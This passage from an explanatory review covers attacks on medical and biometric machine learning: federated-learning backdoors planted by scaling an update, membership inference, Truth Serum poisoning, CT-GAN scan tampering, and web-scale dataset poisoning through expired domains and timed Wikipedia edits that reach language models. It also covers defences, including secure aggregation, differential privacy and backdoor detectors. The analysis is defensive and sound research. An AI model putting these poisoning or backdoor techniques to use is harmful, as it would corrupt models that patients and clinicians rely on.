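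The strength of the objection depends on the detector, and those in the 2025 LivDet competition missed many of the spoofs made from prints left on phone screens. A thief also has time and a choice of targets. Suppose, hypothetically, that a victim used 20 fingerprint readers over the following decades, and each had an independent 5% chance of accepting the spoof. The chance that at least one would accept it is 64%. Few thieves could reach every reader, but the victim's only defence is for every reader they use to be good enough to reject the spoof.

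Some systems store a scrambled version of the fingerprint template and can scramble it differently after a theft. This protects people if the thief took only templates, but not if the thief also took images of their fingerprints.

### Privacy law and the search for poisoned records

Poisoned records are easier to find when someone can examine all the records together. In a November 2025 preprint, Abtahi and colleagues argued that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the European Union's general data protection law, the GDPR, hinder this and "paradoxically might shield attackers from detection".

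In the preprint's main hypothetical example, someone recruits 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software writes the visits into the medical records, and the health system later trains its models on those records. Each visit looks normal by itself, so an investigator would have to compare patients to detect the attack. According to the preprint, both laws prohibit this comparison without the patients' consent or a legal cause, and only the comparison itself could supply that cause.

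Abtahi and colleagues drop most of that claim in the journal version, published two months later. They say that both laws permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, and they describe the remaining difficulties as operational hurdles, not insurmountable legal barriers. They also rate their confidence in the fake-patient scenario as low and note that it has no precedent.

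The text of the laws supports the later version. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records without patients' permission for "health care operations", which include quality review, auditing and fraud detection. Its privacy restrictions do not apply to records stripped of identifying details under its rules. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but using health data requires a further legal ground. The one that Abtahi and colleagues cite, for the quality and safety of health care, requires a supporting EU or national law. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, but flagging odd records for an analyst to review is not normally such a decision.

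The law is a bigger obstacle to sharing data between institutions. Under HIPAA, a hospital may share identifiable records for another hospital's fraud detection only if both have had a relationship with the patient, so a scheme spread over unrelated hospitals would be harder to detect. Abtahi and colleagues also say that most institutions avoid large-scale screening of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. If so, clearer guidance could fix much of the problem without changing the law.

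The preprint estimates that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and longer where privacy rules limit monitoring. These delays are modelled, and according to a footnote, no direct measurement supports them. Secrecy plausibly hinders inspection, but privacy law is weaker evidence of this than systems that hide the data by design, where the problem is easier to demonstrate.

### Federated learning and the scaled update

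Federated learning trains one model across several institutions that keep their data. A server sends the current parameters w to every hospital. Hospital k trains on its own nₖ examples, obtains slightly different parameters wₖ, and sends back the difference, Δₖ = wₖ − w. The server then averages the differences, giving more weight to hospitals with more data:

w ← w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here n is the total number of examples, and the cycle repeats for many rounds.

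Suppose 50 hospitals have 20,000 tissue tiles each, so each hospital has a weight of 1/50 in the average. In the earlier example of the altered tumour tiles, the backdoor worked once the parameter a, which responds to the trigger, had reached −6. One dishonest hospital trains on poisoned tiles until a = −6 in its own copy, while a stays at 0 everywhere else. If it sends this update unchanged, the average value of a is −6/50 = −0.12. A tumour tile with the trigger then scores 2.88 instead of 3, and the model still classifies it as a tumour.

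The hospital can instead multiply the change by 50 and report −300. The average is then −6, so one hospital in fifty can make the shared model classify the tile with the trigger as normal after a single round.

It could also lie about nₖ. If it claimed 200,000 tiles instead of 20,000, and the server accepted that figure, its weight would rise from 2% to 17%.

A hospital that scales its update edits the parameters directly, so this is not data poisoning in the strict sense. The attacker has to control what the hospital's computer sends, so an employee who can only slip altered images into the hospital's archive can't do it.

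A server that sees each update would detect a −300 among zeros. It could also cap the size of every update, for example at 1. The dishonest hospital would then move the average by only 0.02 per round. After 100 rounds, a would be −2, and the model would still give a triggered tumour tile a 73% probability of tumour. Reaching −6 would take 300 rounds. In a real network, honest training might also undo some of the movement.

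### Why encrypted updates are hard to inspect

Many designs hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal a good deal about the patients whose data produced it. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) count access to updates during training among the larger privacy threats, more serious than access to the finished model's answers.

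Secure aggregation solves this with random numbers that cancel out. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The table shows three hospitals, A, B and C, of which C is dishonest. A and B share the number 4,000, A and C share 1,500, and B and C share 2,200.

| Hospital | True update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
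|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4,000 + 1,500 | 5,500 |
| B | 0 | −4,000 + 2,200 | −1,800 |
| C (dishonest) | −300 | −1,500 − 2,200 | −4,000 |
| Total | −300 | 0 | −300 |

The server receives only the correct total. This is enough to detect that the total is unusual, but not to identify who caused it. Looking for large numbers would not help, because hospital A, which is honest, sent the largest one.

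Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that Abtahi and colleagues include among their defences, offer a partial solution. With such a proof, a hospital could show that its hidden update stays under the size limit without revealing the update. This would block an oversized update such as the −300. A harmful update within the limit would still pass, because its size doesn't distinguish it from an honest one.

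### Robust averaging and honest differences

If the server can read the updates, it can replace the average with a rule that ignores extremes. For example, the median of 49 zeros and one −300 is 0. A trimmed mean, which drops the few highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 0.

Honest hospitals can also send extreme updates. Suppose that 5 of the 50 hospitals treat a rare cancer, and their updates raise a parameter that helps to recognise it by 1, while the other 45 hospitals' updates change that parameter by 0. The ordinary average is 0.1, so the model slowly learns to recognise the cancer. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest values. Both of these rules ignore the specialist hospitals' updates as they would an attacker's, so the model never learns to recognise the cancer, which harms those hospitals' patients.

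Attackers can hide malicious updates among these honest differences. If hospitals' updates usually range from −1 to 1, a malicious update of −0.9 looks ordinary. Abtahi and colleagues, who call federated learning a "risk amplifier", argue that robust averaging is inadequate against attackers who keep their updates within the normal range, especially when hospitals adapt a large model by changing under 1% of its parameters.

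Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022), in *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured how far each participant's update lay from the others and gave unusual ones less weight instead of discarding them. On chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, their rule withstood a variety of attacks better than existing robust rules did, including when the participants' data differed. But these attacks were meant to ruin the model's overall performance, which tends to require conspicuous updates, while a backdoor requires much less change.

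Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that attacks meant to lower overall accuracy had little effect under realistic conditions, even against simple defences such as a cap on the size of updates. Much of the earlier alarm came from experiments in which the attacker controlled an unrealistically large share of the participants.

That is good evidence against the broad claim that federated learning is easy to sabotage, but weaker evidence about hospitals. An attacker is unlikely to control even 0.1% of the phones in a system with millions of them, but one dishonest hospital in a group of 50 is 2% of the participants. The main tests also left out backdoors and used no medical data. Federated learning probably makes a backdoor harder to find and trace than pooled data would, since nobody outside the hospital can look at its images. Whether it makes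 a successful attack more likely depends on the cap, the averaging rule and the number of participants.

### Working out who was in the training data

A trained model can leak information about patients even if their records never leave the hospital. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a patient's record was in the training data. This works because models are often slightly more confident about examples they trained on. The attacker submits the record, notes the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis, and uses reference models trained on similar data to judge whether that confidence is more typical of models that trained on the record or of models that did not.

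Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient separately. They used seven clinical datasets, which covered chest X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For every dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that each record was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest. The attack's success on a record is then

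AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) )

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' confidence with and without the record in training, on a logarithmic scale (the logit). Φ converts the result into a probability. As with the AUROC of the cancer classifiers, 0.5 is guessing.

Suppose models give an unusual patient's diagnosis a probability of about 98% if they trained on the patient's record and 88% if they did not. These probabilities correspond to logits of about 4 and 2. If the logits have a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases, the AUC for distinguishing the two cases is 0.99. For a typical patient, the logits might differ by only 0.1, which gives an AUC of 0.55.

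An average over all patients hides the few who are highly vulnerable to an attack. If one patient in a thousand has an AUC of 0.99 and the rest have 0.51, the average is still about 0.51. In all seven datasets, Knolle and colleagues found that attacks that were barely better than guessing overall were close to perfect for a small group of patients.

Larger models put more people at risk. On the skin images, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest model, one in 10,000 for a larger one, and one in ten for a vision transformer first trained on over 14 million ordinary photographs. The transformer was also much better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues explain that a model has to learn unusual cases in detail to do well on other unusual cases, so some of the leakage results from the same learning that makes the model accurate.

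Under-represented patients were often more exposed. The table compares each group's share of the 1% most vulnerable records with its share of the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Share among the most vulnerable records, compared with the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | 2.3 times |
| Emergency department | Black patients | 1.3 times |
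| Emergency department | Patients diagnosed with cancer | 1.2 times |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious for cancer | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |

Suspicious findings stood out even though the mammogram models were trained only to estimate breast density, without any cancer diagnoses. Group size partly explains this, because a rare record has fewer similar examples to blend in with. But the link with size was only weak to moderate, so something else is probably involved too.

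Some of these patients also benefit less from the models. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites research in which chest X-ray classifiers missed disease more often in female, young, Black and low-income patients.

Detecting that a person's record was in a model's training data gives away their diagnosis if the model was trained only on cancer patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the attacker must already know something about the person, and that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially with anonymised data. This is the main objection to treating membership as sensitive, and it holds for broader training sets, such as the records of everyone who visited a large hospital.

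An attacker may not need the full record. In the emergency-department data, some patients remained highly vulnerable to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. An employer or relative might know some of these, though probably not the patient's exact blood pressure.

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model as the only reference, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The attack doesn't require expensive equipment. But the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have partly detected that difference as well as membership.

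### Poisoning that makes a model leak

In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker can make membership inference easier by poisoning the training data. The model's predictions for ordinary patients need not change much, since the attacker's aim is to expose another person's record.

The attacker adds several copies of the target's record with the wrong label. Suppose there are eight copies, and the model is flexible enough to learn how often each label goes with that record. If the true record is not in the training data, every copy has the wrong label, so the model gives the right one a probability near zero. If the true record is in the training data, one example in nine has the right label, and the probability is about 11%. Without poisoning, the two probabilities might have been 94% and 95%, which are much harder to tell apart.

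On a set of small everyday photographs, eight poisoned examples, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of training-set members that the attack identified from 7% to 59%. The attack mislabeled only one non-member in a thousand as a member.

When hospitals train a shared model under encryption, they can't read each other's data directly, but a dishonest hospital can still choose its own training data so that the model reveals the others' data. Tramèr and colleagues make this point about cryptographic training in general.

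The attack requires the target's record or something close to it, a way to add mislabelled examples, and access to the finished model. An attacker with all three may already know the patient's diagnosis, so the attack is useful mainly when membership reveals something the record does not, for instance that the patient later joined another hospital's study of a particular disease. The experiments used no medical data. Since unusual medical records are already easy to identify without poisoning, the technique may matter most for typical patients, whom ordinary membership inference cannot identify.

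### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, describe it as the strongest possible protection for training, one that limits both membership inference and the reconstruction of training images.

The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set S of possible models,

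P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget that uses the same letter, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker initially thinks a patient is equally likely to be in the data or not. Ignoring δ, the model can raise the attacker's certainty to at most 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which in theory is almost no protection, although actual attacks usually fall short of the limit.

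Training needs two changes. The program computes the gradient for each example separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. It then adds random noise to the total before updating the parameters:

w ← w − (η / B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise )

B is the number of examples in the batch, and gᵢ is the gradient for example i. The noise hides the contribution of any single shortened gradient.

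In the tests by Knolle and colleagues, stronger protection reduced the attack's success for patients generally. At an ε of 1, its success against a few patients still exceeded the theoretical limit, because the guarantee covered one record and many patients had several. The formal guarantee weakens quickly as records add up. The mammogram dataset has 360,159 images of 19,429 women, an average of between 18 and 19 each. For a woman with 18 images, an ε of 1 per image can add up to 18, and e¹⁸ is about 66 million. Developers therefore have to apply the guarantee to each patient, which requires more noise for the same ε.

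The noise and the shortening both reduce accuracy, and the shortening affects some patients more than others. If C is 1, a routine example with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full influence, while a rare tumour with a gradient of length 10 keeps a tenth. The patients who most need privacy are often those whose diseases the model learns least well. Knolle and colleagues expect a trade-off between privacy and performance, particularly for rare diseases, though they also cite recent work in which strong privacy guarantees lowered accuracy very little. Both can be true if the accuracy is an average, because a loss confined to rare diseases barely changes the average.

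In principle, differential privacy does protect against the attack in *Truth Serum*, because its guarantee holds whatever else is in the training data, including mislabelled copies of a record. It is much less useful against poisoning in general, because the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. A privacy budget of 1 for one record becomes 3 for three poisoned records and 250 for the 250 that a backdoor might use, which is too high to provide any meaningful limit. Differential privacy also does little about the other reasons for concern, such as fingerprints that can't be replaced once stolen and scans that a second radiologist no longer reads.

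### Harm, likelihood and valuable data in general

An attack or theft does more harm when errors have serious consequences or the data can't be replaced. Leakage adds to the harm and extends it to people who may never use the model. Secrecy mainly makes an attack more likely to succeed, because nobody can check for it, but it also lets the harm go on for longer.

Most of this would apply to other valuable data. A bank's fraud detector makes expensive mistakes, and a model trained on confidential customer records can leak them. Banks that trained a shared model would also have trouble telling maliciously scaled updates from honest differences between institutions. Health and biometric data differ mostly because the harm from exposing them is permanent. A hospital can't withdraw a diagnosis from the people who have read it, whereas a bank can refund money and reissue a card.

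None of the four reasons means that anyone will attack. High stakes make precautions worthwhile even when an attack is less likely, but the likelihood depends on who has the access, skill and motive to carry one out.

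## Who could mount such attacks, and what has happened so far

Researchers who test an attack usually give themselves the access it requires. A real attacker has to obtain that access and has little reason to try if a simpler crime would bring the same reward.

### What each attacker can reach and gain

| Attacker | Access | Possible gain | Easier way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital insider | Stored scans and records, sometimes labels, and the model's answers | Income from extra treatment, revenge, a bribe | Editing the report or the bill |
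| Data supplier | Images or labels before training | A bribe, harm to a competitor | Quietly doing poor work |
| Model vendor | The whole training process and the finished model | Sales of a related test or drug | Changing the threshold for a positive result |
| Fraudster | The images and codes in their own claims | Insurance payments | Billing for work nobody did |
| Malware author | Every file they write, and public upload sites | Each infection the detector would have stopped | Repackaging the malware until it passes |
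| State | Possibly all of the above, through bribery, legal pressure or hacking | Harm to a chosen person, passage through an identity check | Ordinary hacking, forged documents |

In hospitals, the attackers with the most access tend to have the least to gain. A vendor controls everything about training but would probably lose its business if a customer found a backdoor. A vendor that wanted its software to recommend more follow-up tests could lower the threshold for recommending them, which would look like caution. Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually assume vendors run the model honestly but may look at the data. A bribed or angry employee is a more plausible attacker than the vendor itself.

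According to Chang and colleagues, insurers may have the strongest financial motive to manipulate medical AI but typically have little access to the models, so they would probably need an accomplice. Patients, who can alter only the data they supply, might want to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a waiting list for surgery.

Malware authors have both access and motive, and they need no accomplice.

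### The billing-fraud argument

The best-known argument that someone would attack a medical model is about money. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that American health care already rewards people for manipulating the software that approves insurance claims. They were less worried about murder, and Finlayson told the news site Axios that there are "way more effective ways to kill a person" than altering a cancer diagnosis (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019).

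American insurers often pay for each procedure, so doctors gain by billing more and insurers by paying less. Some doctors "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they provided. Finlayson and colleagues estimate medical fraud at $250 billion.

Doctors can also change an insurer's decision without making a false statement, by choosing which accurate billing codes to submit. The Endocrine Society, an American medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

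Finlayson and colleagues expect such tactics to escalate. If an insurer paid for removing a mole only when a classifier called the photograph malignant, fraudsters would first send photographs of other people's melanomas. If the insurer then checked that each photograph came from the right patient, they would add a perturbation to the patient's own photograph.

One objection is that filing a false claim is easier than crafting a perturbation. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) describe a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations, a fraud that required no attack on a model. Chang and colleagues cite a recent US case with 193 defendants, 76 of them medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses.

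The profit from perturbing a photograph for a fraudulent insurance claim depends on how well simpler fraud works. Suppose a claim is worth $200 and the insurer's classifier approves 20% of unaltered photographs of harmless moles. Noise that raised the approval rate to 90% would earn a fraudster an average of $140 more per claim, or $140,000 over 1,000 claims, which would easily cover the cost of the programming. But if the insurer doesn't check whose mole it is, a borrowed photograph of a melanoma might also be approved 90% of the time, and the noise would then earn nothing extra.

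Even with an identity check, a dishonest dermatologist may have an easier way to cheat. Finlayson and colleagues point out that rotating a picture can change a classifier's answer, and that a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. The dermatologist could take ten photographs and submit the most alarming one. This is still an evasion attack, but it requires no mathematics and would be very hard to prove.

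The billing argument is therefore a forecast about what fraudsters will do if insurers require images, check their origin and let software decide. The argument for drug trials is stronger. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that the median cancer drug had brought in $1.67 billion four years after approval. If a regulator let software measure tumours in the trial's scans, a company could gain more from manipulating one trial than a dermatologist could from manipulating images of thousands of moles. The company would also have a reason not to swap the scans for different ones, since outsiders might inspect them later.

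Some manipulation might help patients. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who adds particular phrases to a record so that an insurer's software approves a painkiller the patient badly needs. Slee (2019) replied in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that such "attacks" closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the proposed remedies may do more harm than good. This matters most where the insurer's model is often wrong, because a rule that stopped every workaround would enforce the model's errors.

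### Why real attackers guess

The same objection applies beyond medicine. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff therefore give low priority to the defences researchers propose.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check. The researchers found that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

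This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-calculated perturbation can make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, so a page altered that way might never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove their claim.

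Their criticism of the research is easier to verify. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 covered attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. But real products combine several methods. In Facebook's spam detection system, for example, the early layers block mass attacks, few events reach the main deep-learning layer, and the system delays its final decision, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from their attempts.

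Only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Most attack research measures effort by the number of queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so the attack that used more queries may have taken much less work.

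*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see a detector's parameters and usually can't query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model.

However, attackers who don't compute gradients can still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best and repeat. The one-pixel attack on the mitosis detector worked in much the same way. More advanced methods may also become easier to use, since Finlayson and colleagues thought in 2019 that software could fairly easily make their noise attack widely available. A defender should therefore plan for an attacker who guesses and is limited mainly by the number of guesses.

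### Tampering with CT scans

An attacker inside a hospital network could alter the scans themselves. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. The network replaced a small block of the scan with generated tissue that matched its surroundings.

Three radiologists and a prize-winning cancer-detection model examined 80 scans, 60 of which researchers had altered. The radiologists didn't know about the tampering.

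| Examiner | Called cancerous after tumours were added (30 patients) | Called healthy after tumours were removed (30 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 |
| Detection model | 30 | 26 |

The paper states that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but by these counts it still found cancer in four patients from whose scans the researchers had tried to remove it. In a second round of 20 scans, the radiologists misjudged most of the altered ones even though they knew about the attack. Different parts of the paper give the success rates in that round as 60% or 70% for added tumours and 87% or 90% for removed ones.

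This attack differs from the usual evasion attack because the image itself is false. A better classifier would therefore be fooled just as a good radiologist is, and adversarial training wouldn't help. A digital signature added by the scanner would expose the change.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested how hard it is to reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they entered the radiology department at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and connected a small device to the CT scanner's network cable in 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

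One hospital in 2019 is too little evidence to judge how secure hospitals are today. But a person with access to that hospital's network could add a universal perturbation to a scan as easily as a tumour, so network access was not the main obstacle there. The motives are more speculative. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a state that gives a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis to make the candidate withdraw, and a patient who adds a spinal fracture to support an insurance claim. The insurance fraud is more believable because the attacker profits directly and risks nobody else's health, though follow-up scans might expose it.

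### Buying part of a training set

Poisoning a dataset built from the web can be much cheaper than gaining access to a hospital. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images.

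The buyer can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether replacing pictures is enough. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the collection (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as unsuitable over 90% of the time.

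Three collections of celebrity faces had the same weakness. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.61% of the pictures in one of them, FaceScrub, or about 600. Two of the three came with checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, but nearly all the download programs didn't check them. A face-recognition system trained on such a set could learn to match a name to the wrong face. The training sets for fingerprint spoof detectors mostly come from laboratories, which rules out this attack.

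Medical collections such as CAMELYON consist of files, not lists of web addresses, so buying an expired website wouldn't alter them. But a medical model can still be affected by poisoned web data if it is built on a general model trained on that data. Language models, for instance, learn from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when the copying program would reach a page and change it just beforehand, so that the copy keeps the false text. This is one way an attacker could plant the kind of medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues tested.

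After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten collections they studied, six of the collections adopted the recommended checks. Three newer collections, released in 2023, still did not have these checks.

### Recorded attacks

The clearest record of real poisoning comes from spam filters. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in experiments that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter useless. Spammers later tried something similar on Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", which is label flipping on a live system. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 but doesn't report that any succeeded.

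Bursztein also described real evasion attacks. One spammer hid the names of reputable websites in an invisible part of each email. Underground services test malware against every antivirus program or disguise it until none detects it, and some offer a warranty. Their customers don't need to know how any detector works.

Another case concerns VirusTotal, whose antivirus verdicts many developers use as labels. According to *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Several vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware even though most wouldn't run, according to an early version of the case study, *added VirusTotal case-study*.

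The variants certainly entered the data, but neither account measures a change in any detector's accuracy or identifies the uploader, who might have been deliberately attacking detectors or testing a tool. The case shows that an outsider can get useless files labelled as malware, but it doesn't show a successful poisoning attack.

The VirusTotal case also appears in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by a US non-profit organisation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) took most of its cases from the catalogue. It notes that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. The security company Trend Micro says a newer case it submitted is "based on" a real poisoning attack on a model in the cloud, but this description does not identify the attacker.

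For clinical and biometric models, the published checks are few and narrow.

| Source | Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, 2019 | Health care, with no search method described | No advanced adversarial attacks |
| Apruzzese and colleagues, by February 2023 | AI Incident Database, a public list of failures and misuse | No incidents caused by adversarial examples |
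| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 data | Two collections of web images | No malicious replacements |
| *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, May 2026 | Network intrusion, relying on Apruzzese and colleagues | No concrete evidence that attackers had used gradients |

These checks found no clinical or biometric model that had been poisoned or evaded. But the only search of a general incident database is almost four years old and covered adversarial examples, not poisoning. The checks can't rule out cases that came to light between then and December 2026. Biometric cases may also be hard to find in records, because police who investigate a fake fingerprint or face may record the crime as identity fraud without mentioning that the fake fooled a model.

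### Rare or unnoticed?

The small number of documented attacks could mean that attacks are rare or that people fail to notice them. How strongly it suggests that attacks are rare depends on how likely people are to recognise and report one. If there had been 20 attacks on hospital models, each with a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about one in a million. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 36%.

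Security companies employ people to look for attacks, and they have found some. Hospitals rarely look for altered pixels or poisoned labels, and a successful attack would look like an ordinary software error. Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks in the LAION-400M image collection, but about 183 million images had changed since its release, nearly always for what were probably innocent reasons such as resizing. They could inspect only a few thousand websites, so they could easily have missed a small attack.

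Attacks on clinical models are probably rare, mainly because fraudsters and saboteurs have easier options. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare. This judgement would be weaker if insurers or regulators began to rely on software alone, since that would remove some of those options.

Random checks would provide better evidence. Hospitals could store a checksum when a scanner creates an image and compare it with the checksum of the file the model later receives. If one file in 1,000 had been altered, a random check of 3,000 files would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered file. Such a check would provide little evidence about an attack on one particular patient and would not detect a change made before the scanner produced the file.

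Criminal cases could also provide evidence of such attacks, because investigators who seize a fraudster's computer could look for programs that calculate perturbations. Criminals who sell these programs have to advertise, as sellers of undetectable malware do, so people who watch underground forums would see an active market.

Finally, hospitals could measure how many attacks they miss. With safeguards to protect patients, a test team could insert altered images and mislabelled training examples and count how many the staff report. The absence of reported real attacks would be reassuring if staff found most of the test cases, but it would be little evidence of how often attacks occur if they found almost none.

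## Finding and removing poisoned data and backdoors

Staff would probably miss most of the mislabelled images that a test team planted, so developers also need records and software that can expose poisoning. A company that trains a model on slides pooled from 50 hospitals can examine every training image, but a hospital that downloads a finished model can usually examine only the parameters and the slides it feeds in.

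### Records of origin

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who labelled it and any changes made since. Digital signatures make such records hard to forge. When a hospital releases images, its software calculates a checksum for each file and signs the list of checksums with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from the hospital and that every file still matches its checksum.

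Developers who check digital signatures can detect files that an intruder has swapped on a download site. Signatures don't protect against an employee who alters images before they are signed, or a malware author who openly uploads poisoned files. If the scanner itself signs the images, developers can also detect the employee's changes. The diagnosis is added later and needs its own signature, which proves who chose the label but not that the label is right.

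*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, recommends provenance checks as one of several layers of defence. It also says that vetting all the public data and ready-made models an organisation uses is impractical for any one organisation. Developers therefore need ways to search for poisoned examples in data whose history they can't confirm.

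### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Two methods from 2018 look for a hidden second group of images within a class. Take the earlier example of 100 tumour tiles that carry a pattern and the label "normal", mixed with 5,000 tiles of real normal tissue. The developer trains a network on all the data and records the features aᵢ that a late layer computes for each tile. The spectral signature score of tile i is

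sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

Here ā is the average of the features in the class, and v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are aᵢ − ā. This is the direction in which the features vary most. The developer removes the tiles with the highest scores.

Suppose the poisoned tiles lie 10 units from the clean ones in that direction. Because there are so few poisoned tiles, the class average is 0.2 units from the clean tiles and 9.8 from the poisoned ones. Without ordinary variation, a clean tile would score 0.04 (0.2 squared) and a poisoned tile about 96 (9.8 squared).

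The method assumes that the poison causes the largest variation in the class. If poisoned tiles make up a share c of the class and lie at distance d from the clean ones, they add a variance of c(1 − c)d², which is 1.9 in this example. Staining differences between hospitals could easily add more variance in another direction. Then v would point along the staining difference, and the developer would delete tiles from whichever hospital stains most unusually. With 10 poisoned tiles instead of 100, the variance they add falls to 0.2, so small attacks are harder to find.

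Activation clustering compresses the same features to a few numbers per image and splits each class into two groups of similar images. The developer treats a small group as poisoned. But the program splits even a clean class in two, so the developer must set a limit on how large a suspicious group can be. Images of a rare subtype of a disease can also form a small group and look just like poison.

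### The blind spot in a combined detector

The September 2026 study *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* combined the two methods. Half of an image's score came from its spectral rank within its class, and half from whether clustering flagged it. Clustering could flag the smaller group only if that group held at most 35% of the class.

The attack put a small white square in a corner of each poisoned image and changed its label to one chosen class. The table gives averages over five training runs. AUROC here measures how well the detector ranks poisoned images above clean ones.

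| Dataset and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the chosen class | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poison found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
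| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
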